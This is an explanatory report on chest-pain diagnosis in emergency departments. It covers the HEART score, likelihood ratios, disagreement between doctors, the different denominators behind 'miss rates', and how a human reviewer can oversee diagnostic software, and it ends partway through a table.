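# Human review and error tolerance in high-stakes medical diagnosis: why a zero-error standard is hard to meet

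## What does a diagnostic system with a human in the loop do, and what counts as an error?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician or patient a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation for a particular case. Hospitals use it to read heart tracings, interpret blood tests and estimate how likely a patient is to come to harm in the next few weeks. Patients use it at home, through symptom checkers and chatbots, to help decide whether to seek care. Hospitals usually keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who makes the decision, approves it, or can change it before it takes effect. They do this partly because the software will sometimes be wrong. A zero-tolerance standard is a stricter safeguard that treats any diagnostic error, or any error of a specified kind, as unacceptable.

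Chest pain is a hard case for both safeguards. *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin* (Harris, Heier and colleagues, 2026) reports that chest pain accounts for more than seven million emergency visits a year in the United States. Most of these patients have nothing wrong with their hearts, but a minority have acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart muscle. ACS includes heart attack and also unstable angina, in which the blood supply is failing but the muscle has not yet died.

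A clinician or a program can make two kinds of error when diagnosing a heart attack. They can mistake acid reflux, a strained chest muscle or a panic attack for a heart attack, and the patient is admitted to hospital unnecessarily. Or they can mistake a heart attack for one of those conditions, and the patient goes home with it. *Common Misdiagnoses of Myocardial Infarction* (2009), a review for emergency physicians, gives examples of both. In one study it cites, 58% of patients discharged after admission for possible acute coronary syndrome turned out to have a disorder of the oesophagus. In another, doctors had sent home 19 people with heart attacks, after diagnosing six with "atypical" chest pain, four with muscle or joint pain and one with a stomach or bowel complaint.

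A false alarm can also cause harm. A tear in the wall of the aorta can look like a heart attack, and the drugs for a heart attack make bleeding worse. The same review describes a series of 66 patients with such tears. Doctors misdiagnosed 39% of them, most often with ACS, and 71% of the misdiagnosed patients died.

### One patient's route through the emergency department

Emergency departments sort patients with chest pain by a more or less fixed route. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) sets out this route for the United States. A hypothetical patient is a 58-year-old man who smokes, has high blood pressure and has felt a tightness behind his breastbone for the past hour. He may already have typed his symptoms into a chatbot. At the desk, a nurse may enter them into a program that suggests how urgently he needs a doctor.

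Within ten minutes of his arrival, staff should record and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity taken from the skin. The reader looks mainly for ST-segment elevation, the pattern that defines the type of heart attack known as STEMI. A patient with that pattern goes straight to emergency treatment to reopen the artery. ECG machines commonly print a computer's interpretation next to the trace, so the first written diagnosis often comes from the machine. This man's ECG is normal, but that does not exclude ACS, so staff will repeat it if the pain continues.

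Meanwhile a doctor takes the history, asking what the pain feels like, when it began, where it spreads, and what brings it on or relieves it. The answers are weak evidence. *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), a review of 58 studies, found that history, examination and ECG alone neither confirmed nor excluded ACS. So the next step is a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle.

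His first troponin value is low, but his pain is only an hour old and the protein takes time to appear. Gulati and colleagues would clear a patient on a single sample only if symptoms began at least three hours before arrival. The laboratory therefore measures again after one, two or three hours and compares the results. A rise would show injury to the heart muscle but not its cause, since heart failure, kidney failure and a clot in the lung can all raise troponin. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) describes a machine-learning tool for this step, CoDE-ACS, which was trained on 10,038 patients in Scotland and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. A score below 3 rules out a heart attack, a score of 61 or more points to one, and patients in between stay for observation.

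The next step is a risk score. The HEART score, one of the most widely used, gives up to two points each for History, ECG, Age, Risk factors and Troponin. Our patient gets one point for his age, one for his risk factors and one because the doctor finds his story moderately suspicious. Three points is low risk. If the doctor had found the same story highly suspicious, the patient would have scored four, which is intermediate risk, and stayed for more tests. Inoue and Minamino note that this dependence on the doctor's impression can introduce bias. The HEART Pathway, a later version, replaces the impression with a list of set questions and adds a second troponin test. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* explains that the Pathway was designed to run inside an electronic decision-support tool.

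Gulati and colleagues consider it reasonable to send a patient home without admission or urgent heart tests if the risk of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days is below 1%. Patients at intermediate risk go to an observation unit or a ward for an ultrasound of the heart and often a CT scan of the coronary arteries or a stress test. Patients with new ECG changes or a troponin result that confirms injury are at high risk and go for angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart to examine its arteries.

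### Counting the errors in 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain arrive at a hospital. According to the 2015 review, about 10% of such patients have ACS. At that base rate, 100 of the 1,000 have it and 900 do not. Suppose also that the hospital relies on the HEART score alone, flagging everyone with four points or more and clearing the rest. A pooled analysis of 30 studies and 44,202 patients, listed by the journal club at Washington University in St. Louis, provides the numbers needed to fill in the table.

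| | Has ACS | Does not have ACS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (4 points or more) | 96 | 499 | 595 |
| Cleared (3 points or fewer) | 4 | 401 | 405 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the score flags, here 96 of 100, or 96%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 401 of 900, or about 45%. Both are calculated down the columns of the table, which group patients by whether they actually have the disease, and nobody in the emergency department knows that yet.

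A doctor with a result in hand needs the rows. Of the 595 people flagged, 96 have ACS, so the positive predictive value is 16%, and roughly five out of six alarms are false. Of the 405 cleared, 401 are free of it, a negative predictive value of 99%. (The pooled studies counted major adverse cardiac events over the following weeks, a bundle that usually takes in death, heart attack and procedures to reopen arteries. The table treats that bundle as if it were ACS, which is near enough for arithmetic.)

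### Two figures that share the name "miss rate"

Four patients in the table have ACS and go home. They make up 4% of the 100 patients who have the disease, which is the missed-case rate, or 1 minus the sensitivity. They also make up about 1% of the 405 patients who go home, which is the post-discharge event rate if each of the four has a serious event within the month.

Both are called the "miss rate", often in the same paper. Body (2018), in *The HEART score for early rule out of acute coronary syndromes*, reports that 1.6% of low-risk patients had "missed" events and that the score "missed" 3.3% of patients with events. Both numbers are correct, but they have different denominators. Neither meets a 1% limit, and only the first meets a 2% limit. *Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, another review for clinicians, starts from the common view that a 30-day miss rate below 1% is acceptable and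 translates it into a sensitivity near 99% and a negative predictive value above 99%. These are separate requirements, since the score in the table just about reaches the 99% predictive value with a sensitivity of 96%. If its sensitivity were 99% and everything else stayed the same, it would miss one patient, and about a quarter of 1% of those sent home would have an event.

A third possible denominator is all the patients who came in. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*, followed 10,689 patients, of whom 889 had heart attacks. Doctors had sent 19 of the 889 home, which is 2.1% of the heart attacks and 0.18% of all the patients. In First10EM's commentary *Stress Tests Part 1*, an emergency physician prefers the smaller figure because it is closer to the risk for the person in front of the doctor. It is more useful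 for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how well a department detects heart attacks, because a department could lower it by seeing more patients who aren't having one.

The post-discharge event rate has a milder form of the same weakness. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, it equals

*p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*].

Harris and colleagues, at a hospital in Kentucky, found ACS at the visit in 3.2% of their patients. With that base rate in the formula and the score's accuracy unchanged, the event rate among patients sent home falls from 1% to 0.3%. With a base rate of 22%, it rises to 2.5%, while the missed-case rate is 4% at every base rate.

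In real hospitals, a pathway's accuracy varies between patient groups. *HEART Pathway Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol Implementation* compares the same pathway in two groups. It cleared 82% of a group in which 1% had cardiac events and 20% of a group in which 22% had ACS, and the paper attributes the difference to prevalence. Prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, because the pathway cleared 83% of the patients without the disease in the first group and only 26% in the second. The disease-free patients must have looked very different in the two groups. In the sicker group, the pathway missed two patients, which is about 0.9% of the 220 with ACS and 1% of the 200 cleared.

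The numerator of a miss rate also depends on which outcomes count as misses. In a breakdown of one HEART study obtained by First10EM, 870 patients had low scores and 15 of them (1.7%) had a major cardiac event. Counting only the nine who had heart attacks lowers the rate to 1.0%. Six of the nine heart attacks happened on the day of the visit, when a second troponin test would presumably have caught them, and excluding those lowers the rate to 0.3%. Harris and colleagues also counted strokes and admissions for heart failure. One of the patients their best model failed to flag was a man with a mechanical heart valve. No test for a heart attack would have predicted his stroke, which came 25 days later, after he had not kept up his blood thinner.

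In August 2026 the European and American heart societies, with the World Heart Federation, issued a new definition of myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle from lack of blood. *Top Things to Know* (Nedungadi, 2026) lists three types: primary, from a sudden problem in a coronary artery; secondary, when another acute illness leaves the heart short of oxygen; and procedure-related. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) now describes heart attacks as one type of myocardial infarction. A severely anaemic patient with a secondary infarction may have no blocked artery to open. If a program rules out acute coronary syndrome (ACS) in that patient, whether it has made an error depends on which condition its makers designed it to detect.

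### Four jobs for the human

Whether anyone could have stopped the four patients in the table from going home depends on the role the hospital gives its clinicians. Often the doctor decides, with advice from the software. The doctor has heard the patient's history and seen the ECG, and so can treat the software's score as one more piece of evidence and has independent grounds for disagreeing with it.

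Approving a machine's decision is a different task, in which the software outputs "low risk, discharge" and a clinician signs or overrides it. In the table, the clinician reviews 405 of these clearances, and signing is correct for 401 of them.

A hospital can also use deferral, in which the system decides the cases where its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a human. Suppose the hospital sent home everyone the score cleared, and doctors saw only the other 595. No doctor would then see any of the four missed patients. Deferral protects against errors in cases that the system flags as uncertain, but not against mistakes it makes with high confidence.

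In an audit, a senior doctor reviews a sample of discharges afterwards, or a safety officer tracks how many patients come back. This doesn't help the four patients whose discharge has already taken effect, and strictly speaking the auditor is not in the loop for them. The findings can, however, be used to change the threshold for the next thousand patients.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that came out of a research seminar. They separate handover, where a person takes over at the limit of the system's competence, from error detection, where a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Their most demanding goal is for human and machine together to do better than either alone. In their brain-scan example, a radiologist corrects a report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety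 officer watches for a decline in the software's accuracy. One person can hold several of these jobs. Gaube and colleagues also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### Three meanings of "zero tolerance"

That warning matters because people use "zero tolerance" in at least three senses. It can be an aspiration, as when Pope and colleagues end their paper by calling for continued efforts to reduce missed diagnoses. A hospital can work towards zero for decades without promising to reach it.

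A zero-error standard can also be a rule for assigning blame, under which a missed heart attack proves that somebody was at fault. Malpractice cases tend toward this rule. *HEART Score Mitigates Risk but With Important Shortcomings* warns emergency physicians that plaintiffs' lawyers use clerical slips in the record as evidence of inattention. But a doctor who followed the score exactly would send home all 405 cleared patients on the same grounds, even though four of those decisions would look like negligence a month later and the rest like good medicine.

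The remaining sense is a numerical requirement that the missed-case rate be zero. The strictest version also allows no false alarms, so the cells that hold 4 and 499 would both have to be zero. The American College of Emergency Physicians has called a zero miss rate unreasonable, according to JournalFeed's *Is the HEART Score Accurate Enough?*. This is the sense that evidence can support or refute, and the following sections mainly test it.

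A zero-error limit means the same thing whether the denominator is the patients with the disease, the patients sent home or everyone who came in. Any other limit needs its denominator stated. In the table, a 1% limit allows one missed patient if it applies to people with ACS, four if to people sent home, and ten if to everyone who came in.

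## Why can't symptoms settle whether chest pain is a heart attack?

In the table, 100 of the 1,000 people with chest pain have ACS, so each patient's chance of having it is 10% before a doctor asks any questions. To send someone home under a 1% limit, the doctor needs evidence that lowers that chance about tenfold. Symptoms alone seldom lower it that much, and they seldom raise it enough to confirm a heart attack.

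The likelihood ratio measures how much a symptom should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease. It is the share of people with the disease who have the symptom, divided by the share of people without the disease who have it. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the symptom is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

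*Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* lists pain that spreads to both arms among the most telling symptoms, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and a specificity of 96%. About 36 of the 900 people without ACS would therefore have this pain, as would about 10 of the 100 with ACS, so someone who has it has a 22% chance of ACS (10 out of 46). The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2.6 gives 2.6 to 9, or 22% again. About 90 of the 100 people with ACS don't have pain in both arms, so its absence only lowers the chance from 10% to 9%.

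If the doctor then presses on the patient's chest and this brings on the same pain, that points towards a muscle or rib. TheNNT's *Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a page that tabulates the review's ratios, gives 0.28 for this finding. By itself, the finding lowers a 10% probability to 3%. In the patient with pain in both arms, it lowers the probability from 22% to between 7% and 8%, so two of the more informative findings together leave it close to the original 10%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two findings are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.) Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% would take a ratio of about 0.09.

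| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Chance of ACS, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pain spreads to both arms | 2.6 | 22% |
| Pain spreads to left arm | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sweating | 1.3–1.4 | 13% |
| Nausea or vomiting | 0.92–1.1 | 9–11% |
| Pressing the chest reproduces the pain | 0.28 | 3% |
| ECG shows ST-segment depression | 5.3 | 37% |
| ECG shows any sign of poor blood supply | 3.6 | 29% |
| ECG shows no such sign | 0.74 | 8% |

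ECG changes raise the estimate further. ST-segment depression, a dip in the stretch of the trace that rises in a STEMI, takes the chance to 37%. New ST elevation is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio for heart attack of 22 cited in a 2017 review by Dezman, Mattu and Body, which turns a 10% chance into 71%. But an ECG without signs of poor blood supply lowers the chance only a little, less than a tender chest does.

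The likelihood ratios are uncertain. An earlier review, summarised in AAFP's *Predictors of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, gave pain in both arms a ratio of 7.1 for heart attack, which would raise a 10% chance to 44%. REBEL EM's *Does My Patient with Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* notes that the lower figure of 2.6 comes from a single study, as do the figures for all the physical findings. The newest pooled analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024), covers 24 studies and 72,992 patients. It puts the ratio for chest tenderness at 0.24, close to the older figure, but with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.51. Within that interval, a tender chest could lower a 10% chance to just above the 1% limit or only to 5%.

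### The doctor's impression of the whole story

Doctors judge symptoms together, and their overall impression can be more informative than any single symptom. Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, asked emergency doctors in Lund, Sweden, to rate how strongly the histories of 1,151 patients suggested ACS. A history rated typical of ACS had a likelihood ratio of 4.3. One rated not suspicious had a ratio of 0.02, which would reduce a 10% chance of ACS to 0.2%. Only one of the 415 patients with such a history had ACS.

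There are reasons to doubt that figure, which would let a good history rule out ACS by itself if it held up elsewhere. The doctors were supposed to ignore the ECG and the first troponin result when they judged the story, but they usually had both. For patients who went home, the final diagnosis was the emergency doctor's own unless ACS came to light within 30 days. Mokhtari and colleagues cite another study in which doctors recorded their impression before the blood results, and 2.8% of the patients they thought had non-cardiac pain had a cardiac event within 30 days. Doctors most need the history for patients with a normal ECG and a normal first troponin, and in that group the ratio for a typical story fell from 4.3 to 1.9.

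*Value and limitations of chest pain history in the evaluation of patients*, a 2005 review, concluded that no element of the history, alone or in combination, identifies patients who can safely go home without tests. In another review, Dezman and colleagues found that doctors' overall impressions were poor predictors, with little sign that experience improved them.

### From the feeling to the software

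A program has a further handicap because patients must put their sensations into words, and researchers then group those words into categories. The 58-year-old man in the emergency department describes the feeling behind his breastbone as "tightness". Another man might call it "indigestion", as a patient described by Dezman and colleagues did. Someone typing into a chatbot has to find the word without a doctor's prompting. Where a study had not separated pain from heaviness or tightness, Raat and colleagues counted all of it as "oppressive pain". That category has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, so the man's tightness raises his chance of ACS from 10% to about 12%.

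What happens next depends on the questions asked and on what the doctor writes down. A Stockholm project called CLEOS-CPDS measured this step. Its software, CLEOS, interviews patients on a tablet and chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the tablet histories of 1,000 stable patients with physicians' records of the same visits. The physicians could not see the tablet answers.

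The physicians' records had large gaps. The tablet interviews contained enough information for a complete HEART score in 67% of patients, while the records did so in none. A partial history was sometimes enough, because the points already counted put the patient above the low-risk range. Including those cases, the tablet interviews gave a usable score for 75% of patients and the records for 31%. Physicians had noted whether rest relieved the pain in only 70 of the 1,000 cases. Brandberg and colleagues concede that a doctor may ask a question and weigh the answer without recording it, but a program that reads the record can't use an unrecorded answer.

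Where both sources had an answer, they often disagreed. For example, both covered sweating in 518 patients, and their answers matched in 78% of them. But most patients had not been sweating, so two sources with mostly "no" answers would often match by luck. At the rates in this study, chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For sweating, kappa was 0.28.

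Agreement between the tablet and the physician's record had a kappa of 0.25 for pain in the centre of the chest and 0.85 for diabetes. Central pain appeared only on the tablet for 363 patients and only in the physician's record for 38. Patients generally know whether they have diabetes, and there is a test for it. No test can show which source was right about where a pain was, and some patients may have honestly given different answers at different times, since they used the tablet before or after seeing the doctor.

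The last loss of information occurs when a program turns a patient's answers into a score. To fill in the History item of the HEART score, the Stockholm team counted three features: central pain, pain brought on by exertion or emotion, and relief from rest or nitrate drugs. Patients with all three features got two points, those with two got one point, and those with one or none got zero. Pain spreading to both arms did not count. A sweating patient with central pain that spread to both arms, came on at rest and would not go away would score zero for history, because only the central pain is one of the three features.

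Better data collection helps, but it doesn't prevent every missed case. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) combined the tablet histories with ECG readings and troponin values to calculate four risk scores, and checked the patients' outcomes over 30 days. The scores' sensitivities for major cardiac events ranged from 91% to 97%. The HEART score put 406 patients in its low-risk group, and six of them (1.5%) had an event. The best of the four scores, which relies more on troponin, missed two of 286. These figures exclude patients who gave too few answers for a score, often because they were tired or had already gone home.

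### Two doctors scoring the same patient

Doctors also disagree about symptoms. According to REBEL EM, agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, is 0.29 to 0.37 for the quality, location and spread of chest pain and for accompanying symptoms. Kappa is more than 0.55 for the ECG and more than 0.60 for risk factors.

Mosley, Davis and Truax (2025), in *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, measured how well doctors agree on a score used to decide which patients can go home. At a hospital in the southeastern United States, the attending physician, who is the senior doctor in charge, and a resident, who is still in training, each recorded a HEART score for the same patient before they could confer. Across 75 pairs of scores, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26. In 14 pairs (18.7%), one doctor scored the patient 3 or less,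 low enough for discharge, while the other gave a score of 4 or more.

In the first 50 pairs, the doctors had no instructions beyond the question, and 12 pairs (24%) fell on opposite sides of the threshold. In the second phase, which the pandemic cut short at 25 pairs, the envelope included a standard form explaining how to score each item, and two pairs (8%) fell on opposite sides. These numbers are too small to establish that the form reduced disagreement. The odds ratio was 0.25, with a confidence interval from below 0.01 to above 1,000, so the data are compatible with the form removing nearly all disagreement or making it much worse. Even with the form, residents scored the ECG higher than attendings did in seven of the 25 cases and the history higher in six.

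Mosley and colleagues nevertheless call the agreement "good", although a kappa of 0.26 is only "fair" on their own scale. The mismatch may partly come from what the kappa measures. The paper describes it as agreement on whether the score was low, but the published counts give a kappa of about 0.58 for that comparison. They give 0.26 if the two doctors wrote the same number for 28 of the 75 patients, so the reported figure is probably for agreement on exact scores. The doctors' scores were on the same side of the threshold 81% of the time, in line with the 78% and 84% that the paper quotes from earlier studies. Years of experience made no detectable difference, which matters because the paper asks whether attendings can rely on their residents' scores.

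For that purpose, 81% may be good enough. But it is hard to reconcile with a limit of 1%, because the recommendation for nearly one patient in five depended on which doctor did the scoring. The study didn't follow the patients, so it can't show which doctor was right when two disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

Things other than the pain may also affect the scores. In a Saudi survey of 523 physicians (Hawati, Binobaid and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*), 39% scored the history too high when the patient appeared very distressed. The survey is weak evidence, though, because its cardiologists most often picked age as the most subjective part of the score, so they may have misread the question.

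### Women, older patients and the word "atypical"

Some people with acute coronary syndrome (ACS) have no chest pain. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, 82% of the women and 86% of the men with ACS had chest pain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly one patient in six had none and would never enter a pathway that begins with chest pain.

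Two reviews object, for almost opposite reasons, to the long-standing teaching that women's heart attacks are "atypical". *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies and 10,730 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome (ACS), argues that women have their own pattern of symptoms. Women were 1.4 times as likely as men to report nausea and vomiting, 1.7 times as likely to report palpitations and 1.8 times as likely to report shoulder pain. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndromes* emphasises how much the symptoms overlap. It notes that about 90% of both women and men with heart attacks report chest pain or pressure, and that the claim that women's symptoms are atypical rests on retrospective data.

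The findings are compatible, because women with heart attacks have chest pain about as often as men but more often have other symptoms with it. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndromes* says that women often report three or more. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology* reports a small gap in classic chest pain among younger patients, 88.3% of women against 92.4% of men, and says that many of the differences in symptoms shrink with age. Age also complicates the comparison, since the women in the meta-analysis were on average four years older than the men.

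These comparisons don't measure how well a symptom distinguishes patients with ACS from those without it, as a likelihood ratio would. Women with suspected ACS report more nausea than men, but women without ACS may report more of it too, so nausea isn't necessarily a better sign of ACS in women. A program that added points for nausea in women could produce more false alarms while detecting few additional cases.

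The 2021 US chest pain guideline dropped the term "atypical". *Sex differences in the management and outcome of acute coronary syndrome* attributes the change to the lack of any reference group for "typical" pain, and says the guideline prefers "cardiac" and "noncardiac". These terms avoid treating one group's symptoms as the norm, but choosing between them requires the doctor to name the cause of the pain, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

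The diagnostic value of symptoms varies more clearly with age than with sex. Dezman and colleagues describe a study of 531 patients in which acute coronary syndrome (ACS) became more likely as the number of typical symptoms rose, but only in people under 70. *Retrospective Analysis of Atypical Chest Pain Presentations in Older Adults* (Somo, Okobi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a US survey of patients over 65. Seven of the 15 people with ACS had come in with complaints other than chest pain, about the same proportion as among people without ACS, but 15 cases are too few to draw conclusions from.

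*Higher Frequency of Undetected Acute Coronary Syndrome in Elderly Patients* (Hong, Bae and colleagues, 2021) used a larger sample of 11,323 patients at eight Korean hospitals. Among people whom doctors had judged free of ACS, 18 of 7,186 younger adults (0.25%) and 16 of 1,998 older ones (0.8%) returned within 30 days and were diagnosed with it. The older patients had the higher rate even though they had stayed longer in the emergency department. The paper's headline figures of 2.9% and 6.1% are shares of the patients who returned.

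### When two patients look the same to the program

Suppose two patients give a program the same answers and have the same ECG reading and troponin value, but only one is having a heart attack. The program bases its diagnosis on those inputs, so it gives both patients the same diagnosis, which is wrong for one of them. A better algorithm or more training data would not help. Choosing each diagnosis at random would get both right at most one time in four.

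The same reasoning gives a minimum error, called the irreducible error, for any set of inputs. If a fraction *q* of the patients who share those inputs have the disease, a program must misclassify at least a fraction *q* or 1 − *q* of them, whichever is smaller.

Doctors in the Lund study labelled 327 patients' histories typical of acute coronary syndrome (ACS), 409 nonspecific and 415 not suspicious. Of these patients, 126, 19 and 1, respectively, had ACS. A program that received only the label would make the fewest errors by clearing everybody, because people with ACS are a minority in every group. All 146 of its errors would be missed cases. To miss nobody, it would have to flag all 1,151 patients, including the 1,005 without ACS.

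Real programs receive far more than a label, and with enough detail no two patients are identical. Detail that tracks the disease does reduce the error, but it also has to be reliable. When a history taken on a tablet and one taken by a physician differ on whether the same patient's pain is in the middle of the chest, a program that separates two patients by that answer may only be separating two ways of taking a history. Other details, such as nausea in the table of ratios, are accurate but uninformative.

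The error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. A second troponin test or a scan can distinguish between patients who looked the same an hour earlier, and so can a doctor at the bedside who notices something missing from the program's inputs. A reviewer who sees only those inputs has the same limit as the program.

Even the usual tests sometimes can't distinguish a heart attack from other causes of chest pain. Of the 34 Korean patients who came back with ACS, one had ST depression on the first visit and two had raised troponin. The hospital database had no details of their symptoms, which might have distinguished some of them, and a few may have become ill only after they went home. But when they returned, only six had changes on their ECG. To flag the patients who had neither ST depression nor raised troponin on the first visit, a program would also have had to flag everyone else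 with the same results, in a group of 9,184 people whom doctors had judged free of ACS.

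## How often do doctors miss a heart attack, and how many misses do they accept?

Doctors work from the same ambiguous evidence as the programs, and they also send home some people who are having heart attacks. Their miss rate is the obvious standard for judging software, but published figures range from about one in a thousand to one in four, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

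The best-known figures come from a review that the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned from Johns Hopkins University. In *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian (2022) drew on 279 studies and estimated that emergency departments make a diagnostic error in 5.7% of all visits. They also estimated that emergency departments miss 1.5% of heart attacks, compared with 17% of strokes and 36% of torn or ruptured aortas.

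### Two hospitals behind the 5.7%

The overall rate combines results from two European hospitals. For patients sent home, Newman-Toker and colleagues used a study from a Spanish university hospital. Over four months in 2004, 250 of its 32,523 eligible emergency patients came back unexpectedly within 72 hours with the same complaint. Outside reviewers judged the first diagnosis wrong in 20% of these patients and in 4% (ten) of 250 comparison patients who had not come back. Because so few people returned, the rate for everyone sent home is close to the comparison group's 4%.

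For admitted patients, the review used a Swiss study of 755 people, which compared the emergency department's diagnosis with the one recorded at the end of the hospital stay. The two diagnoses differed in 42% of cases, and in 12.3% the difference was clinically important.

The weighted average of 4.1% for people sent home and 12.3% for people admitted is 5.7% if about one in five patients is admitted. Elsewhere the review gives the US admission share as 12.4%, which would lower the average to 5.1%. This discrepancy matters less than whether two European hospitals can represent every US emergency department.

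The estimate of deaths is based on even less evidence. A Canadian study followed 503 emergency patients, one of whom died after doctors were slow to diagnose a torn aorta. That is a rate of 0.2%, or roughly 250,000 deaths a year across 130 million US emergency visits. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues called that interval implausibly wide and used other data to narrow it to between 0.1% and 0.4%.

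### The emergency physicians' objections

Nine emergency-medicine organisations, including the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), argued in a letter of protest, ACEP's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), that an emergency doctor's job is to stabilise patients and find immediate threats to life, often with only a provisional diagnosis. If the ward team reaches a different diagnosis after days of tests, they argued, the first one was not necessarily an error. This is a fair criticism of the Swiss figure, and the Swiss researchers had declined to call the differences errors. It has less force for heart attacks, because they are among the immediate threats that emergency departments are meant to find.

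The signatories also objected to the choice of countries. They wrote that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still had none. They wanted the malpractice data removed because lawyers select cases for the size of the likely payout and frame them around individual failures.

Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied that they had not meant to single out emergency physicians, since error rates in other parts of medicine are similar. They pointed out that the review had called a rate of "just 5.7 percent" a testament to those physicians' skill. They accepted that the underlying studies were imperfect and needed confirmation, but argued that the variation between hospitals showed room for improvement.

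Freeman reports in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* that Kristen Panthagani, an emergency physician in training at Yale, argued that 503 patients are too few to estimate a death rate. The review team answered that they had checked the 0.2% death rate against other sources. One check in the review was the finding that 0.12% of older Medicare patients died within a week of going home with a diagnosis that was not life-threatening. That figure includes deaths that a better diagnosis would not have prevented, so it shows that 0.2% is possible but does not confirm it.

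Other studies give far lower rates. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* cites estimates between zero and 0.0074% and concludes that nobody knows the true rate. Newman-Toker and colleagues think these studies undercount, because most found errors only when a patient came back to the same hospital. A comparison from Ottawa supports their view. The same lead researcher measured harm from diagnostic error twice at the same two hospitals, and found it in 0.11% of visits by searching records and in 2.0% by telephoning patients afterward. But the telephone study enrolled only patients from the high-acuity areas, so sicker patients may account for part of the eighteenfold difference.

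In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study*, Pines (2022), an emergency physician who peer-reviewed the draft report, writes that he called the report's national estimates "a fatal flaw" and said they should be removed. Yet he recommends the method behind most of its heart attack data as a good way for hospitals to track errors. The dispute was mainly about the 5.7% figure and the estimate of deaths, and the heart attack figure has much better support.

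### What each study counts as a missed heart attack

That figure pools five large studies. The researchers started with people in hospital with a confirmed heart attack and checked whether an emergency department had sent them home in the previous 7 to 30 days. The pooled estimate was 1.5% (confidence interval 1.0% to 2.2%). The data leave out people who died at home or whose heart attack was too mild to bring them back.

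One of the five was an analysis by Daniel Waxman and colleagues of Medicare records from 2006 to 2014. Some patients visit an emergency department for an unrelated reason shortly before a heart attack. UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* explains that the researchers estimated how often this happens from an earlier period, before the emergency could have begun, and counted only discharges above that rate as missed diagnoses. They estimated that 2.3% of heart attacks were missed, with no significant trend over the nine years, Vogt reports. Across all the emergencies they studied, missed diagnoses were more common among women, patients under 65 and people with chronic conditions such as dementia or diabetes. Waxman and colleagues concluded that further improvement "may prove difficult", according to Tedesco (2018).

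Even in the cases left after subtracting the coincidences, a doctor might not have been able to make the diagnosis at the first visit, because an artery can narrow for weeks and close days after the patient goes home. These extra discharges are better described as missed opportunities than as proven mistakes.

Pope and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following patients forward from their arrival. They found that doctors had missed 19 of 889 heart attacks, or 2.1%. Their data date from 1993, when hospitals did not yet have troponin tests and relied on a less sensitive blood marker. Newman-Toker and colleagues reason that better tests should have lowered the rate since then, so their own figure of 1.5% is probably close to the truth. The inference is reasonable, but the two figures come from different hospitals and methods.

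It is not known whether the missed patients fared worse. First10EM calls the mortality identical, at 10.5% for missed patients and 9.7% for those whose heart attacks doctors had caught. But only 19 patients were missed, two of whom died, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.3 to 4.1.

All these studies count a heart attack as missed only if the patient went home. A stricter definition, which also counts patients admitted with the wrong diagnosis, gives a very different rate. In another study in the review, 25.6% of people admitted to hospital with heart attacks had an admitting diagnosis other than acute coronary syndrome (ACS), most often another heart problem. Only 17% of these patients had cardiac catheterisation, compared with 39% of those diagnosed correctly.

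Rates for people sent home are much lower than rates for people with heart attacks, because most people sent home were never having one.

| Study | Counted as a miss | Out of | Rate |
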